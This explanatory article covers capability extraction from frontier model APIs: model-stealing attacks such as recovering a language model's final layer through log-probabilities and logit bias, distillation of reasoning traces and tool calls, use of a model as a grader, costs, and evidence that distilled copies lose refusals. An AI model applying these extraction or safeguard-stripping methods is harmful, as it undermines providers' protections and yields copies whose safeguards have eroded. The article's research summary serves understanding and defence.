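# Capability extraction and the restrictions it puts on frontier model APIs

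## What capability extraction means

Capability extraction means using an AI model's outputs to reproduce its abilities in another model without permission from the original model's provider. Companies that sell access to the most capable models consider it both a safety risk and a commercial threat, and limit what their services return partly to prevent it.

Those limits affect ordinary software work. Suppose a developer is building a tool that sorts insurance claims. For each claim, the program asks Anthropic's model Claude for a short record in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. One field holds the decision, and another, named "reasoning", is meant to hold the model's full thinking. Anthropic's newer models can refuse this request. The response then arrives in the normal format, but with a refusal notice and the category "reasoning_extraction" in place of text. Anthropic's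 developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists a reasoning field in JSON output among the common causes of this refusal.

The developer may have good reasons for wanting that field. It helps in finding out why the tool misjudged a claim, and asking a model to work through a problem before answering was for years standard advice for getting better answers. Anthropic worries about someone collecting the same field from a hundred thousand requests, because reasoning paired with questions and answers makes good training material for another model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of something close to our developer's request, which was asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic also concedes that a single prompt of this sort can look benign. Its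 example asks for an expert data analyst who gives "complete and transparent reasoning", and a developer with one account and an awkward field name could send much the same words. The company says that such a prompt points to copying when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### Models, weights and outputs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the leading versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine how the function behaves, and the developer sets them during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, alter it and train it to stop refusing requests.

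Some developers publish their models' weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software uses the API to send requests to the model and receive its output, but the customer has no access to the weights.

Many recent models also generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI calls it protected reasoning. Providers commonly hide the trace and show a shortened account, called a reasoning summary, instead. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable for training.

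Distillation means training one model, the student, on data produced by another model, the teacher. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the term often used to mean training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, whereas ordinary training would give it only the correct answer. People now also use the term for training on a stronger model's written answers or reasoning traces. The institute adds that a frontier model may also judge the student's attempts.

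### Where permission comes in

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own flagship models into smaller ones that fit on a phone or cost less to run. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. It also notes that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to business customers.

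The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) tries to define which distillation is objectionable. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it represents companies that stand to lose from distillation. The brief counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or when an open model's licence permits it. Adversarial distillation "often involves covert or indirect access". The copier sees only the teacher model's outputs, trains a student model on them, and often breaks the provider's terms of use by doing so. The student's capability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and partly on how much computing power it has for training, so the copier still needs chips.

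The Forum's two authorised cases leave out customers who use a provider's own distillation tools, though these customers clearly have permission. It seems better to draw the line by whether the provider has given permission, since the training method can be identical with or without it. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that the Chinese firms they caught were violating their terms of service, which are a contract.

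OpenAI and Anthropic define the offence somewhat differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines adversarial distillation as any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation attacks" only for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. If a university group openly trained a small research model on several thousand answers from a closed API, against the provider's terms, this would probably be adversarial distillation under OpenAI's definition, but it would not be a distillation attack under Anthropic's.

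Grey-area cases are common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2 writes that Ai2's Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models, and that using closed APIs for distillation "has always been a grey area". Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Capability extraction in the broad sense covers all such unauthorised copying, whether concealed or not. Its main form is adversarial distillation.

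### Four acts that are easy to confuse

"Stealing a model" can refer to quite different acts, such as taking the weights, working out exact parameters from the API's responses, or training a student model on the outputs. Getting a model to perform a harmful task is a separate matter, although news reports often mention them together.

Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or an insider, and it gives the thief a copy that behaves exactly as the original does. CNAS therefore lists industrial espionage and adversarial distillation as separate routes to catching up in AI. The campaign that OpenAI reported in September is an example of extraction without a break-in. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to make it reproduce hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

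Working out parameters through queries has a longer academic history. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied what they called model extraction attacks on services that sold predictions from small models. One popular type, logistic regression, takes an input x made up of d numbers and returns a confidence value p, where

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

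The model's secret parameters are the d weights in w and the number β. Rearranging the model's formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation, so an outsider who submits d + 1 random inputs and reads the confidence values can almost always solve for every unknown. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's service, using models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. In one case, they needed only 650 queries and 70 seconds to make a copy that agreed with the target on every input they tested. Withholding the confidence values slowed extraction but didn't stop it. With only labels, they could still match various models on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries.

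This algebra does not recover a whole language model, which is far larger, but it has worked on one layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the last step of the computation, where the model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than l (in Meta's LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and l is 32,000), at most h sets of scores can be independent, and every further set is a combination of those. A researcher who collects more than h sets can therefore find h, the width of the model, by counting the independent ones. The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown h × h transformation.

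No commercial API returned the full list of scores. Some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and also let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, an option called logit bias. The researchers could combine these two features to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full final layer of those models would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

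The providers responded by changing their APIs. According to a companion web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023, Google made its changes after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not exposed. Developers had legitimate uses for logit bias, such as forcing a model's output into a fixed form, so these limits are an early example of a tradeoff between security and usefulness that recurs with later restrictions.

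Nobody got a working copy of GPT-3.5 this way, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past the final layer, because the steps before it are not linear. Later work has also found technical details in API responses. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to tell from a single call which number format a model used internally. Such details may interest a competitor, but they do not transfer any of the model's skills.

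Training a student model on a teacher's outputs transfers skill without requiring the teacher's parameters. Following earlier research, Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks aimed at fidelity, where the copy must give the same output as the target on every input, from attacks aimed at accuracy, where it must only perform equally well on some kind of task. Distillation aims at accuracy. The student has its own weights and may have a quite different design, and it can be poor at history but still have learned most of what its maker wanted it to learn about writing code.

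Opinion has shifted on whether extracting capabilities is cheaper than training a model. According to the 2024 web post, people generally thought, as its writers had, that stealing or distilling a model would mostly be no cheaper than training one's own. Two years later, Anthropic claimed that competitors could acquire capabilities in a fraction of the usual time and at a fraction of the usual cost. It gave no figures for the saving, and it has a commercial interest in the claim.

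In misuse, a person wants the model's answer itself, such as working malware, and doesn't use it to train a second model. Extraction can consist entirely of harmless requests. OpenAI gives the example of a student model that learns from many benign answers about coding and defensive security, and so gains skills that are also useful to an attacker. A filter that judges only whether each answer is dangerous would allow all of these answers, which is a large part of why providers have built separate checks for extraction.

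### Helping to build a rival

A model can also help a competitor without supplying training data. An engineer at a rival company might ask it to debug training code or plan an experiment, then use the advice to build a better model from scratch.

Anthropic also restricts help with developing frontier language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company planned in June 2026 to quietly degrade Claude Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at such work. Researchers objected, above all to the secrecy, and a day later Anthropic said it would openly pass these requests to a less capable model. The competitive concern is similar to the one behind controls on extraction, but the rule affects different people. A scientist who studies how language models train may have requests rerouted without ever saving an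 output.

### What an API returns and what it is worth

How much a copier gains depends on which outputs it can collect. Besides text, an API may return tool calls, which are a model's instructions to run a program or search a database. It may also return a model's judgments of other answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model, the component that scores a student model's attempts in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

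Providers guard the hidden trace more closely than any other output, though evidence for its extra value is mixed. In an internal study, OpenAI trained students from the same starting model. Some learned from what users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions), and others learned from the teacher's exact traces. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the students trained on exact traces usually did better after a first round of training. After further training, they stayed ahead only at the highest level of computation OpenAI tested, and the students trained on user-visible output did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the tests were cybersecurity benchmarks and that the computation was the student's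 budget for producing answers. OpenAI takes the results as support for protecting traces, but they also suggest that a copier can learn a good deal from what every paying customer receives.

| Output | What it contains | Worth to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The answer | Question-and-answer pairs for training, usually without the working |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for possible next tokens | A fuller training signal than the chosen word alone; also the basis of parameter recovery |
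| Reasoning summary | A shortened account of the working | Part of the method; enough for students to win at lower computation in OpenAI's study |
| Reasoning trace | The full intermediate text | The working itself, including steps that the answer omits; in OpenAI's study, an advantage that narrowed with further training |
| Tool calls | The model's instructions to other software | Examples of how to carry a long task through; a main target of the campaigns that Anthropic reported |
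| Judgements of other answers | Scores, comparisons or critiques | A grader for the student's own attempts, and sometimes the criteria behind the grades |

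## How one model's outputs train another

Distillation usually starts from a student model that can already read, write and reason to some degree. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides the training of a language model into three broad stages. Pre-training gives the model language, general reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds knowledge of a field, such as medicine or a company's internal documents. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through maths problems. Copiers mostly use a teacher's outputs in post-training, so they need a pre-trained model first, and many take one with published weights.

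Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026) describes a small case from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used them to further train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. Larger projects use similar steps with more automation.

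### From a list of tasks to a trained student

The copier begins by choosing tasks. CNAS points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Someone who wants a better coding model, for example, would collect programming problems. Tasks can come from exam papers, public code repositories or a model that writes new ones.

A program then sends each task to the teacher and saves the response. The response to a maths problem might be a page of text. For agentic work, where a model acts through other software over many steps, it is a trajectory, a log of each action the teacher took and its result. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters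 that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer.

Much of the effort goes into deciding which outputs to keep. A developer can check a maths answer against a known result, or run a program against tests, and discard the failures. Other outputs need a person or a model to judge them. Infobae mentions an April 2025 Alibaba project that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training text in languages other than Chinese. The text was corrected and scored before being used to train smaller Qwen models.

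Throwing out all of the teacher's failed attempts tends to remove the harder tasks, which may be the ones the student most needs. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares five ways of producing reasoning traces for training. The first keeps every trace the teacher writes, and the second keeps only those that reach the correct answer. The third gives the teacher the correct answer and asks for an explanation. The other two change only the failed traces, either replacing them with such explanations or asking the teacher to revise its reasoning using the answer. Augmented traces improved the students, but performance fell when answers consistently leaked into the traces, probably because a student trained on explanations written backwards from a known answer gets little practice at finding one.

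Once the data is ready, the copier fine-tunes the student, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to produce the saved text. The copier often then applies reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts.

### What fine-tuning minimises

Call the task x and the teacher's response y, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The student, with weights θ, assigns a probability to each token given the task and all the earlier tokens. Fine-tuning on sampled text minimises the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's tokens:

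L_text(θ) = − Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.1. If it gave that token a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all the saved responses. The formula doesn't use the teacher's internal workings, so the copier needs only the text. This works even when the two models use different vocabularies, because the copier can split the text into the student's own tokens.

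Developers also choose which tokens count towards the sum. In a trajectory, they normally count the teacher's actions but not the results returned by other software. Mistakes in this set-up can make the student worse. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that a model trained naively on reasoning traces, without the finished summaries, often went on reasoning when asked for a summary. The researchers avoided this by keeping the ordinary summarisation prompt during training and computing the loss only over the trace tokens.

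Distillation in its older sense uses more than text. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classification model could learn from labels that a larger one had produced. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the best-known version in 2015. Their student learns from soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, after a temperature T has flattened them. If the teacher gives token i the score zᵢ, its soft label is

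qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The student's probabilities pᵢ come from the same formula with the student's own scores, and training minimises

L_soft(θ) = − Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ,

added up over the positions in the text. When developers combine this with an ordinary loss on correct answers, they usually multiply it by T², because flattening shrinks its effect on the weights by roughly that factor.

Suppose a teacher can complete "The capital of Australia is" with only three tokens, and gives Canberra a score of 4, Sydney 2 and Melbourne 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A saved answer would usually contain just the word Canberra, but the student can also learn from the soft labels that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. A higher temperature gives such differences among the unlikely tokens more weight.

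The method can work very well for a developer who has both models. Techzine gives the example of DistilBERT, which researchers at Hugging Face built in 2019 from Google's language model BERT. It was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and kept 97% of the original's performance.

Distillation is harder for an outsider, because L_soft requires the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert writes that this technical form of distillation is impossible through an API, since APIs don't expose the necessary information. If an API returns log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, a copier could manage a truncated version at best. On-policy distillation, the method Lu describes, has the same problem, because the student generates the text and the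 teacher must supply a probability for each token of it.

A copier can partly make up for the missing probabilities with more queries. If it sampled the teacher's next token many times at ordinary settings, each token would appear about as often as its probability implies, so the average of L_text would approach L_soft at T = 1. This would take many samples, because Melbourne would appear only about once in sixty draws. Most copiers, however, want a skill and have little use for the teacher's exact distribution.

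### Using the teacher to grade and to set tasks

A teacher can improve a student without writing anything for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student writes k attempts at the same task, y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᵏ⁾, and a grader gives each a score rᵢ. A simple version then minimises

L_RL(θ) = − (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ln p_θ(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x),

where r̄ is the average score. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The student supplies all the text here, and the grader supplies only the scores.

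For maths and code, an automatic check can often score the answer. A research plan or a customer-service reply has no such check, so developers commonly ask a strong model to grade it against a rubric, which is what Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing with Claude. Each grade may be only a few tokens long, but the grader has to read every attempt, and live training needs a steady supply of fresh grades because the attempts change as the student improves. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude in a live run, because DeepSeek had spread its access so widely. A copier can also collect a fixed set of judgements and train its own reward model on them, and then it no longer needs the API.

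Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, and good ones take a lot of work to write. A useful coding task might consist of a program with a bug, an instruction to fix it, and tests that pass only after a correct fix. A strong model can write all three. The student then practises against the tests, and its training data may contain no solutions written by the teacher.

OpenAI now names such uses in its rules, although they don't fit the usual idea of copying answers. Its revised usage policies took effect on 20 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). They prohibit customers who are building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using those models or their outputs to create training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data.

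### Why the working carries more than the answer

If the answer to a word problem is 42, a student trained only on the answer gets one or two tokens to learn from, and many faulty methods would also produce 42. A reasoning trace shows which quantities to combine and in what order, and perhaps a false start and how the teacher detected it. The trace may be several hundred tokens long, and each token has its own term in L_text.

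Learning to write out its working also lets a student model do more computation on a problem, because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces. The student can spread a long calculation over many tokens, while one that has learned to answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into the first few. The Frontier Model Forum counts the distillation of reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

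Customers value worked answers too. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam et al., 2026) points out that whatever makes a model's outputs more useful can also make the model easier to copy. It treats this as a game between a teacher model that has to stay useful and a student model that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples.

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested how much a student model can learn from a teacher model without seeing its reasoning traces. The researchers trained students on the teacher's actions in long agentic tasks and left the reasoning section of each record empty. To limit how far the student drifted from its original behaviour, they penalised departures from the initial model on text the student itself had generated. When they switched reasoning back on, the student reasoned in its own style and still acted like the teacher.

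Kopiczko and colleagues tested mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. The teacher was the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Training on its actions alone raised the small student, Qwen3-4B, from 7% to 18% and the larger Qwen3-32B from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the small student further to 35%, a larger gain than the actions alone had produced.

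The same method works on a closed model, because it uses only actions and summaries. Kopiczko and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries that the API returns. Qwen3-4B went from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults. These gains are large, but the student is very small and had a lot of room to improve. Only OpenAI has Luna's hidden traces, so we don't know how much more the student would have improved by training on them.

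More reasoning isn't always better for the student either. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, longer reasoning chains and larger thinking budgets notably reduced performance, to the researchers' surprise.

### OpenAI's trace-transfer study

In November 2026, OpenAI published an internal study that made a comparison outsiders can't make. The teacher, a model from OpenAI's flagship Astra class, worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI gave one student the content that users normally see and an identical student the teacher's exact traces.

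OpenAI fine-tuned both students and tested them, then put both through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and tested them again. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The other, SEC-bench Pro, also tests cybersecurity skills. OpenAI varied how much reasoning the students could do at test time, up to about 520,000 tokens on a weighted count. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores from OpenAI's results:

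| Benchmark | Stage of training | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Student trained on visible content | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
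| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, exact traces helped on both benchmarks and at both stages. Reinforcement learning widened their lead on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. At the small budget, though, the student trained on visible content scored higher. Perhaps a student that has learned to imitate long traces needs a larger budget to finish them, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

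OKdiario reports that after reinforcement learning, the traces helped only at the maximum budget, while Asianet Newsable reports that they helped at "higher inference budgets", which suggests more than one. The scores for 16,000 and 520,000 tokens fit both accounts, so the traces could have begun to help anywhere between those two budgets.

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces can limit the transfer of capabilities. It argued that exact traces in bulk, even from permitted work, could give a student skills beyond the original tasks. Its emphasis on the largest budget has some merit, since an attacker with a valuable target would presumably let the model think for as long as it needed. But at that budget, the student trained on visible content reached about 73% of the score of the student trained on exact traces on ExploitBench, and about 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning also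 raised its SEC-bench Pro score by 29 points, several times the advantage from exact traces.

The study tested only one student model, and its author has a commercial interest. OpenAI says it will test other students and training procedures, which seems important because heavier reinforcement learning might shrink or enlarge the advantage of traces. 日本時事新聞 also gives no score for the student before distillation, so we can't tell how much of either result came from the teacher.

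### What the outputs cost

Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax gives an idea of the quantities involved. As Toner told the Senate, it concerned more than 16 million interactions. The cost depends on the length of the responses and the price, so an estimate has to assume both. Suppose that each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens and that the provider charged $25 per million output tokens:

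16 million × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $800,000.

The length assumption matters most. Lambert, in Interconnects, supposes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agentic coding. At the same assumed price, 16 million exchanges would then cost between $4 million and $10 million. A copier who discards three out of four responses pays four times as much for each usable example. These figures exclude staff, accounts and the computing power to train the student. They also exclude input tokens, which can add up in agentic work because each step usually sends the earlier conversation again.

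At the other end of the scale, 5,000 responses like those in the Shanghai project would cost $250 on the original assumptions.

Lambert says companies pay for this because an API gives them the use of someone else's computing power. A developer could generate synthetic training data on its own chips, and Ai2 used millions of hours of chip time for its Olmo 3 models, partly through research credits. But a large cluster requires a heavy financial commitment, while an API charges only for what the customer uses. He adds that for a Chinese company that is short of chips but not money, getting into a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

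### What outputs cannot supply

A copier can pay for good data and still end up with a worse student. Lambert reports that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly harmed the student, and he calls distillation fundamentally a research problem. Gains can also be short-lived. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* tests an earlier method that selects examples once, based on the student's uncertainty about them. The student improved at first and then degraded severely.

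Even a large campaign also yields only a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training ByteDance's large models, cited an industry guess that leading American developers now pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens. The 32 billion tokens in the cost example are less than 0.02% of that. They would be enough for fine-tuning, since Lambert puts one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets at 20 billion tokens. A copier can therefore add a great deal to a model's post-training, but somebody must first have paid for a capable base model.

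Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do, because the student has to learn from its own attempts and another model's text can't replace them. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in this kind of training. The Straits Times likewise reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's claim that distilling at scale still takes substantial compute, and infers that export controls on chips directly constrain it.

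Zhu said that if a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its pre-training was any good. He also expects distillation to become less valuable as models do more of their thinking in internal representations that people can't read. ByteDance could improve its reputation by saying that it develops its models independently, but his point about pre-training would apply to any developer.

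### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Lambert thinks distillation helps the Chinese companies, considerably in some areas, but is not a crucial factor in their post-training capabilities. He gives no percentage. He expects the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models, and he suspects that a small team ran them without most of the organisation knowing. Moonshot AI and MiniMax together accounted for more than 16 million exchanges, or 150 to 400 billion tokens on his assumptions, and he thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers Claude especially valuable as a teacher model for agentic behaviour, at least until other models catch up.

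According to Infobae, an American official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap with American ones. This is a belief rather than a measurement, and it comes from a government that was pressing Beijing over the practice.

Zhu's remarks support parts of both views. He called distillation the easiest choice for a company that wants to release a fairly strong model within months. Earlier, in July, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming had reportedly told staff that the company would not rely on it, even if that meant falling behind competitors for a time. Evidently ByteDance's leaders think that avoiding distillation puts a company at a real disadvantage, but also that a company can't reach the frontier through distillation.

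Some of the disagreement is about how much model output the companies collected. Lambert's estimate is based on the campaigns Anthropic detected, and he concedes that nobody knows how much these companies used Claude for other projects or used other American models. The several trillion tokens in Zhu's example are about ten times Lambert's upper figure. If undetected collection reached that level, the official's view would be easier to defend.

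Attribution is difficult even with full records. Interconnects describes a chain in which a developer uses a GPT model to make a first batch of data, trains a small specialised model on it to convert PDFs into clean text, and runs that model on a huge number of documents. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the result. A strict definition might count the final model as distilled from GPT, although the GPT model may have contributed little beyond skill at reading documents.

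The experiments with small students can't show how much distillation helped Chinese flagship models either. Qwen3-4B solved 7% of AppWorld's tasks before it learned from GPT-5.6 Luna, and a model that weak has far more to gain from a teacher than a flagship model does. The most informative test would train the same large model with and without American models' outputs, using equal computing power, but a company accused of copying has little reason to publish such a comparison. On present evidence, distillation probably saved some Chinese developers considerable time on particular skills, especially agentic coding. Anyone claiming that it is the main reason for their progress would need to account for their base models and reinforcement learning, which take computing power and expertise of their own.

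## Why providers treat copying as a safety risk

American providers call unauthorised copying dangerous as well as unfair, whether distillation explains most of China's recent progress or only part of it. They argue that a copy lacks the original's protections, that it can acquire dangerous skills from harmless answers, and that a rival state's armed forces may obtain it. A good copy would also cost these companies money, which is a reason to check their safety claims against evidence from other sources.

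### Losing the safeguards

A provider protects its model in layers. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs safety classifiers (separate automated checks on requests and outputs), and monitors accounts for abuse. The argument from lost safeguards runs as follows:

1. These protections sit in the original model's weights or in the service around it.
2. A copier takes only outputs and trains a different model on them, so the ability moves and the protections stay behind.
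3. The copier doesn't add comparable protections of its own.
4. Copying therefore produces a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

The third premise usually goes unstated, although any developer can give a distilled model safety training. Anthropic writes that copies are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, which could be true even if developers merely neglected safety training, but it reports no test of this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a stronger claim that requires intent. According to ASIS International, he wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

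The second premise is clearly true of classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the provider's own systems. It is less clearly true of refusals, because refusing is a behaviour and student models learn behaviours from text.

A copier can remove refusals from the training data without intending to. To build a better coding model, the copier sends the teacher coding tasks, few of which should trigger a refusal. If the teacher refuses 300 of 100,000 tasks, the tests that filter out wrong answers also remove those 300 refusals, because a refusal contains no working program. The copier then fine-tunes the student only on the remaining responses, so the student gets no training in declining requests.

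How the student then handles a dangerous request depends on its earlier training and on how much distillation has altered its effects. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but eroded their existing refusals. The prompt template, the fixed wording around each training example, could make the damage worse. The researchers trained only small sets of added weights but expect training all the weights to have the same effect, perhaps of a different size. A model distilled with the provider's permission could lose refusals too.

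Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested something closer to extraction. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a small medical model, and trained Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the harmless question-and-answer pairs, at a cost of about $12. When they tested the models on 50 dangerous prompts, the newly trained model gave unsafe answers to 86%, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for the original LLaMA-3.

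That comes to 43, 33 and 23 unsafe answers, and the gap between the student and its starting point is too large to be explained by chance. But Meditron, the teacher, gives unsafe answers to two-thirds of such prompts, so it has few safeguards that copying could lose, and the student may have learned some of its unsafe behavior from Meditron. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a heavily protected model such as Claude is copied.

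### Whether a student can inherit caution

If the copier leaves refusals in the data, the student can learn them. Some developers transfer caution on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered so heavily that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and reports that the student picked up the safety behaviour without the blanket refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students became more or less safe depending on which teacher supplied the reasoning they learned from. Safety was the goal in both cases, so these results show what a careful copier could do.

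The safety results are more mixed when developers distil mainly for reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. In one test of attempts to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time and the ordinary models 96.5%. But the distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts (10.5% against 4.9%) and rarely declined questions about events after their training data ended.

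A student model can acquire a teacher's traits even from text unrelated to those traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which students acquired hidden traits from a deliberately altered teacher through unrelated data. Removing every refusal from the training data might therefore still leave the student with some of the teacher's caution, but the student could also acquire the teacher's hidden faults.

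### Tests of models accused of copying

Outside researchers have tested two models from Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) compares Kimi K2.5 with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 had similar dual-use capabilities to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some of the researchers belonged to Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the evaluation was not entirely independent of the dispute.

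The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in July. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations in a test environment. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the test does not compare how often the models refuse.

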